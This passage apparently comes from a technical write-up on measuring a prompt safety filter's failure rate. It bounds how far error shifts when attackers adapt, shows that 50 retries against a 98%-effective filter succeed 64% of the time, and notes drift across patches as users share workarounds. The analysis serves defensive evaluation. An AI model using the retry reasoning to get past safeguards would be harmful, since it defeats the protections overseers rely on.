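If only attackers react, and their share of the traffic stays the same, T cannot move by more than that share. In the example, the overall error is therefore at most 0 + 0.02 = 2%, and this limit is exact. It is useful for the overall failure rate, but it holds even if every attack succeeds. Attackers can also keep trying until an attempt works. If a filter catches 98% of the wordings an attacker tries, and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

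The movements can also add up. If each patch moves T by up to 0.01, a sample of user prompts from ten patches ago may differ from the current T by as much as 0.10. Comparing unlabelled prompts from before and after a patch can reveal a large movement, although a domain classifier may underestimate it. A labelled sample from a limited release can also be out of date, because the first users wrote their prompts before anyone had time to find and share a way around the filter.
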